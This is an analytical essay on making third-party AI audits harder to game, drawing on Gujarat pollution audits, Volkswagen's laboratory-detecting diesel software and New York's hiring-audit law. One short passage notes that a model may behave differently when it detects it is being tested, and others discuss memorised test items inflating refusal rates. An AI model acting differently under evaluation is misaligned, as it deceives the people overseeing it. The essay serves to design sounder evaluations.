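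An evaluator can help readers by listing what it left out of a report and whether the omissions changed its conclusions. Sato, a member of METR's technical staff, did this in an online reply about METR's evaluation of GPT-5. METR had removed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of this affected the conclusions. Such a list would be better in the report itself, with the reason for each omission and the name of whoever asked for it. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for similar openness about access and terms, and links to METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 as an early use of AEF-1.

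### What is missing compared with Gujarat

| Gujarat treatment | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider assigns the auditor at random | No, Anthropic chooses | No, OpenAI chooses |
| A central fund pays a fixed fee | Partly, since donors support METR independently | Partly for METR; no common fund for the others |
| A second organisation back-checks a random sample | None announced | None announced |
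| Accurate auditors earn more | No | No |

OpenAI generally gives outside assessors funding or subsidised computing and doesn't tie payment to the results, according to the marketing company Stan Ventures. Separating payment from results removes the most direct pressure on assessors, but they may still hope for another contract. Apollo Research has a useful rule that bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, but the rule doesn't cover Apollo's own interest in working with that company again.

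The new agreements give evaluators much deeper access than most earlier AI audits did, which makes accurate reports possible. The Gujarat reforms solved a different problem. Auditors there could already visit the plants and take any measurement they needed, and the reforms gave them a reason to report accurately.

### Back-checking an AI audit

A back-check can start without the developer's help. A second organisation could rescore a random 20% of the transcripts without seeing the original scores. This would catch careless or lenient scoring, but not weak prompts or a model version that differed from the one in the contract. To check for those, the second organisation needs to rerun some tests, so the developer has to keep the exact version available.

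In Gujarat, each plant's audit had a one in five chance of a back-check, so an auditor who filed false reports on ten plants had about an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked. AI evaluators do far fewer audits, so checking one audit in five would leave most evaluators unchecked for long periods. Back-checking part of every audit makes more sense.

Suppose the evaluator in the specimen cyber protocol reports no successes in 300 attempts, and a second team then makes 60 attempts under the same conditions. If the true success rate were 1%, which is about the highest rate consistent with the first result, the second team would see three or more successes only about 2% of the time. Three successes would be a good reason to investigate. The cause could be a different model version or a fault in the setup, so the protocol shouldn't define every mismatch as misconduct. No successes in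 60 attempts would be only weak support for the first result, because this would happen about 55% of the time even if the true rate were 1%.

Paying evaluators for accuracy is harder to transfer to AI audits. It could work for scoring, where a second team can apply the same rubric to the same transcripts. In open-ended testing, it would reward evaluators for matching the second team's findings, so they might leave out an unusual attack that only they had discovered.

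### An auditor of auditors

Someone has to assign evaluators, hold the money and organise the back-checks. American financial auditing offers a partial model for such a body. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a private non-profit corporation began to oversee the auditors of public companies. It decides who may audit, investigates auditors' work and fines them. But companies still choose and pay their auditors, and Congress did not require companies to rotate auditors, although three former heads of the securities regulator had testified in favour of this.

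An "auditor of auditors" for AI could keep a register of qualified evaluators and collect fees from developers into a common fund. It could also commission back-checks and, if its staff could read the unredacted text, rule on disputed redactions. It would also need protection from the industry, because developers that pay all its costs could try to weaken it. Setting the fee by law and barring developers and evaluators from its governing board would reduce that risk.

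The strongest objection to random assignment is the shortage of qualified evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, and the researchers could allocate plants according to each firm's capacity. In AI, by contrast, METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A random draw could also assign an independent evaluator that lacks the skills to do a good audit, which would be no improvement.

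Higher and more predictable pay might attract more evaluators. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the reformed system than it could use, probably because it paid well. But those auditors were already certified, whereas AI evaluators would have to recruit and train people whom developers also want to hire.

The shortage is a much weaker objection to the other parts of the reform. A common fund can pay a fixed fee even if only one organisation is qualified to do the work. Universities and government institutes, rather than the few qualified evaluators, could do the back-checks, much as the engineering colleges did, by rescoring transcripts or repeating selected tests. This would also avoid the risk that evaluators go easy on each other in the hope of lenient treatment in return.

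Developers could therefore begin with the common fund and back-checks, and leave full random assignment until the field is larger. Until then, the overseeing body could choose an evaluator with the necessary skills and let the developer object only on grounds listed beforehand, such as a conflict of interest or a poor security record. If more than one evaluator is suitable, it would make sense to choose between them at random.

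## How audited organisations satisfy a fixed protocol without meeting its purpose

Back-checks can catch an auditor who reports a false reading, but they don't help if the reading is correct and the organisation under audit has arranged for it to look good. An organisation that knows the test can tune its product to perform well on it. It can also escape the audit altogether by using a decision that the rules leave open. Finally, the auditor and the organisation can both do only what the rules require.

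### The cars that passed in the laboratory

American regulators approved diesel cars by running them on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. The sequence was public, and any competent laboratory could repeat the test. In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) measured what three such cars emitted in ordinary driving, using portable instruments on five California routes through cities, along motorways and over hills. Two of the cars also went through the official test at the state regulator's laboratory.

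The study labels the cars A, B and C, and slides by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers, name the models. The limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Car | In the laboratory | On the five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| A, Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B, Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km, a little over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
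| C, BMW X5 | No laboratory test | At or below the limit, except on hills (about 10 times) |

The road tests should have favoured the cars, because their engines were already warm and cold engines usually emit more. The Jetta emitted 19% to 90% more while cleaning its soot filter, but that is far too little to explain the excess. Volkswagen had programmed its cars to recognise the laboratory cycle and run their emission controls fully only then. *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of this in September 2015 and said the study had raised questions about the cars' emissions. A project with a budget of about $69,000 had found the problem, which the EPA's routine checks on cars already in use had missed.

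Moving the test from the laboratory to the road was not enough by itself to expose the excess emissions. On a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, the Passat averaged six times the limit, but it stayed below the limit on flat stretches with the cruise control set to 120 km/h. The car would have passed a road test made up only of such stretches, and the researchers caught the excess because their routes varied.

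Thompson and colleagues tested three cars, too few to show how common the problem was, and limited their conclusions to those three. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the research organisation that had commissioned the work, then combined their results with European data in ICCT (2014), which covered 15 diesel cars and 97 trips. Most of the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to a group already preparing road tests for the European Union.

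Those tests began in 2017. A driver takes the car onto public roads for 90 to 120 minutes, divided roughly equally between urban, rural and motorway driving. The rules set limits for conditions such as temperature and altitude, but the traffic and weather differ each time. At first, a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. A later ICCT analysis of European diesels built before the road tests began found "suspicious" levels in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages. The ICCT set the threshold for "suspicious" itself, so these figures justify investigation but don't prove that each manufacturer cheated.

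### A law that let employers decide whether it applied

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires a yearly bias audit of software that helps to choose whom to hire or promote. The law prescribes the calculation. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30/40, or 0.75. American employers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the law sets no minimum and requires employers only to publish the figures.

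The rules are less strict about the rest of the audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they let the auditor or a standards body decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. But the employer had already made the most important decision.

The law covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose an employer gives the score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and experience 25%. The software then needs an audit. If the employer raises the interview to 40% and lowers experience to 20%, the score no longer outweighs every other criterion, so the same software doesn't need one. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls employers' discretion over whether the law covers them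 "unfettered".

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit results in late 2023. The students searched as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. After checking the students' findings, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

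The other 253 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have published a report where the students didn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance": outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others had to. When the team wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. One other had stopped using the software for jobs in New York. Most of the sampled employers hire graduates of Cornell University, so the proportions may differ for other kinds of work.

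Employers also appear to publish their results selectively. Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of that figure. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a poor ratio, since it could help somebody sue for discrimination. A lawsuit can cost much more than the fine for a violation, which is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

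Enforcement did little to correct this. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, reviewed the city agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency had examined 32 published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The agency had a workbook for such reviews but didn't use it. It relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. Few complaints arrived, and National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the agency had not checked whether its system for receiving them worked.

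The agency accepted most of the recommendations. It has since gained staff, money and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). These should help it act against employers that ignore the law, but it still can't act against the employer that changed its weights from 40, 35 and 25 to 40, 40 and 20, because that employer is complying with the law.

A broader definition would make the manoeuvre harder. Draft rules in Illinois would require employers to notify people whenever AI influences or facilitates a covered employment decision, however little weight it carries, but would not require a bias audit. Another remedy is to require every employer that uses hiring software to file a short statement explaining how it uses the score and why it believes the law does or doesn't apply. An inspector could check whether that statement is true, but couldn't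 tell from a missing audit report alone why it was missing.

AI developers can similarly satisfy a protocol while keeping a model out of the audit. A developer might describe a new model as a minor update, or keep it for internal use because the contract covers only public releases. The protocol should therefore require the developer to list every model it runs and explain why it leaves any out of the audit. The evaluator can compare the list with records of computing use.

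### Effort that shrinks to the checklist

An evaluator with a fixed list of tests and too little time has a reason to stop looking at anything else. Suppose an evaluator has 20 days for an audit, and the required tests used to take 12. If a new protocol adds six days of tests without extending the audit, the time for following up odd behaviour falls from eight days to two. The report will look more thorough than the last one, but it will leave out anything the evaluator would have found in the six lost days.

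There seems to be no solid evidence that this happens in real inspections. A convincing study would track problems that were never on the list and measure whether inspectors found fewer of them after the list was introduced, even though just as many existed. The King County restaurant study comes closest. If the new form had drawn attention away from the items that inspectors still recorded from memory, a gap should have opened between those and the checklist items, but the researchers detected none. This is some evidence against a large effect, though the comparison would not have revealed a decline in attention to both groups.

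Other cases are suggestive at best. Nuclear inspectors concentrated on the sites Iraq had declared while it pursued a secret programme, but their mandate directed them there, so the case is weak evidence about their effort. The audit reports under Local Law 144 usually contained the required tables with minimal explanation, and Wright and colleagues judged that none explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. The rules also allowed auditors to omit groups that made up less than 2% of the data, and the published reports left out 20% of the ratios for this reason. But there were no earlier audits to compare these with, so there is no evidence that auditors used to do more.

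The lack of evidence is a reason to measure the problem before adding remedies. An evaluator could log the hours spent on required and open-ended work, and record which kind of work produced each important finding. If a longer protocol reduces the open-ended hours from one audit to the next, the contract can reserve a minimum number of hours for open-ended work.

### Tests that the model has already seen

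Public test items can enter a model's training data without anyone intending it, because developers collect text from the internet, where people discuss the items. In a test of dangerous abilities, remembered answers make the model look more capable than it is and may cause a false alarm. If the test measures safeguards, remembered answers make them look stronger than they are, which favours the developer.

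Suppose a model refuses 60% of harmful requests it has never seen, and all those it met in training. If half of a public test was in the training data, the model refuses

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%.

An evaluator can check for this by writing new requests of the same kind and difficulty and comparing the results. With 200 old requests and 200 new ones, the expected gap of 20 percentage points would have a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, so the evaluator would usually detect it. Detecting a smaller leak would require a larger test. The comparison fails if the new requests are harder, so someone should rate the difficulty of both sets without knowing which is which.

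A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so good audit results may not carry over to ordinary use.

### Making the test harder to prepare for

Keeping the items secret helps prevent leaks, but this protection weakens with use because the developer can keep a copy of any task run on its servers. A contract can forbid the developer to train on the copy, though an outsider would struggle to verify this. Retiring each task after use is safer, but an evaluator with 100 secret networks who uses ten per audit would run out after ten audits. A program that generates new networks from a template would last longer. However, a model trained on enough examples could learn the template, and some of the generated networks may be harder than others.

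Varying the test conditions works even if the developer knows the possible conditions in advance. For the e-mail agent, the protocol could publish five languages, five conversation lengths, five types of attachment and five ways of asking for the file, which gives 625 combinations. The evaluator would draw combinations at random after the developer has submitted the agent. A developer that trains its agent to behave well in all 625 has done much of what its customers want, so preparing for the test is less of a problem.

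Published limits on test conditions protect the developer, who can object to an unrealistic condition beforehand and knows that the evaluator can't invent a bizarre one to make the agent fail. But a dishonest developer can also use the limits to learn which conditions won't be tested. For example, a car could run cleanly at every temperature covered by the European rules and pollute at other temperatures. To check for this, the evaluator can run a few tests outside the limits and report the results separately, without counting them towards the verdict.

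Auditors can avoid the artificial test by observing a system in real use. The road measurements worked because the Volkswagens' software had no laboratory cycle to detect. For AI, an auditor could read a sample of customers' sessions, with names and private details removed. This suits common behaviour, such as an agent exceeding its instructions. It is poor at revealing abilities that few people try to use, such as helping with a pathogen, because random samples usually miss rare cases. Customers also bear the harm from any failure the auditor finds this way, so observation should come after pre-release testing and never replace it.

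Protocols also need revision on a fixed date, because organisations learn how to pass them and somebody usually benefits from leaving them unchanged. Europe's road tests began about three years after Thompson and colleagues published their results, which is longer than most AI models stay in use. A known date lets a developer hurry a launch to avoid the stricter version, but the protocol can prevent this by applying whichever version is in force on the day of release. Running the old and new versions together for one round would show how much of any change in scores comes from the test.

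Varying the test conditions seems the best starting point, since it makes preparation less harmful without hiding the rules. Secret tasks are still necessary where a model could memorise the answers.

### Secrecy now and publication later

If only the evaluator can see the tasks, it could choose easy ones, replace them after a bad result or drop a few that caused trouble. The developer can't show that a task was faulty, and the public has to trust both sides. Publishing everything in advance would expose those choices but ruin the test.

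A sealed protocol eases the conflict. Before the audit, the evaluator publishes what people need to know at that stage, along with a hash that fixes the secret parts, as described earlier. After the audit, on a date set in advance, the evaluator reveals those parts so that people can check them.

| Part of the protocol | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, threshold, scoring rules and minimum effort | Public | Public, with a log of any departures |
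| Range of conditions | Public | Public, with the combinations drawn |
| Final tasks and exact prompts | Sealed | Published and retired |
| Hazardous details | Sealed | Open only to a named outside body |

If the specimen cyber audit finds that the model took over none of the ten networks, a critic may suspect that the evaluator chose unusually strong defences. Once the evaluator opens the file, the critic can compare the networks with the published range, repeat the random draw and check that the hash matches.

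Sealing a test plan shows only that its text hasn't changed. An evaluator can still seal a plan for a weak test, and the model may have been on sale for months before anyone reads it. Someone independent of both the evaluator and the audited organisation should therefore read the sealed plan before testing begins and have the power to send it back. The organisation that later back-checks the results could do this.

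Opening the file also means the tasks can't be reused in later audits. If a simulated network takes three staff days to build, replacing ten after each audit takes 30. An evaluator who can't spare that time could publish three, drawn at random after the audit, and let the independent reader inspect the other seven. Each network needs its own hash so that the evaluator can open one without revealing the rest.
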